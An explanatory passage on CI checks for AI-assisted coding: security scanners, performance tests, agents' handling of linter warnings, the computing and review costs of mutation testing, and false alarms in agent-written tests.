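A project can add other checks to its CI workflow to catch vulnerable or slow code. A security scanner inspects code without running it, so it doesn't need an input that triggers the fault. It can trace user input into a shell command, find a password in the source code or compare the project's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities. It is unlikely to detect that one customer of a shop can read another's invoice, because whether that is allowed depends on the shop's policy.

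A performance test can cap the number of database queries, for example at five for a page with 100 invoices. To check running time, CI can run the old and new code alternately on the same machine and fail if the new code is consistently more than 20% slower.

An agent that fixes one warning may introduce others. Sonwane and colleagues gave agents lists of style violations from linters. On Java projects, the agents corrected 64% to 81% of the listed violations, but their finished code had more than five uncorrected or new violations for each one on the list. CI should therefore compare all warnings before and after a change, not just check whether the original ones are gone. Blocking only new warnings lets a project adopt a scanner without first fixing all the warnings in its old code.

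### Computing time, false alarms and decisions

Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time because the suite may have to run once per mutant. With 300 mutants and a two-minute suite, that is ten hours on one machine. Running only the tests that execute the changed line reduces the time, as does Google's limit of one mutant per line. Model fees are often modest. Naziri and colleagues paid about $2.20 for tests of one feature with Claude Opus 5.

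Sorting out false alarms can take more effort. Opus 5's tests produced 627 distinct failures, and the researchers judged 9 of a sample of 30 to be real. At that rate about 190 would be real, though the sample is compatible with anything from 104 to 300. At five minutes each, checking all 627 would take about 52 hours. At Meta, automatic assessors cut the failures that people had to review by about 70%, and engineers could dismiss an intended change in a few minutes.

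Some alarms take longer because nobody has decided what the software should do. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent reported that the class `LookupDict` did not behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, although its name and code suggested it should. A maintainer had explained in 2022 that this was intentional. The researchers who reviewed the agent's reports often disagreed at first about which bugs were valid. When maintainers settle such a question, they can record the answer in the documentation and in a test so the next agent does not raise the same alarm.
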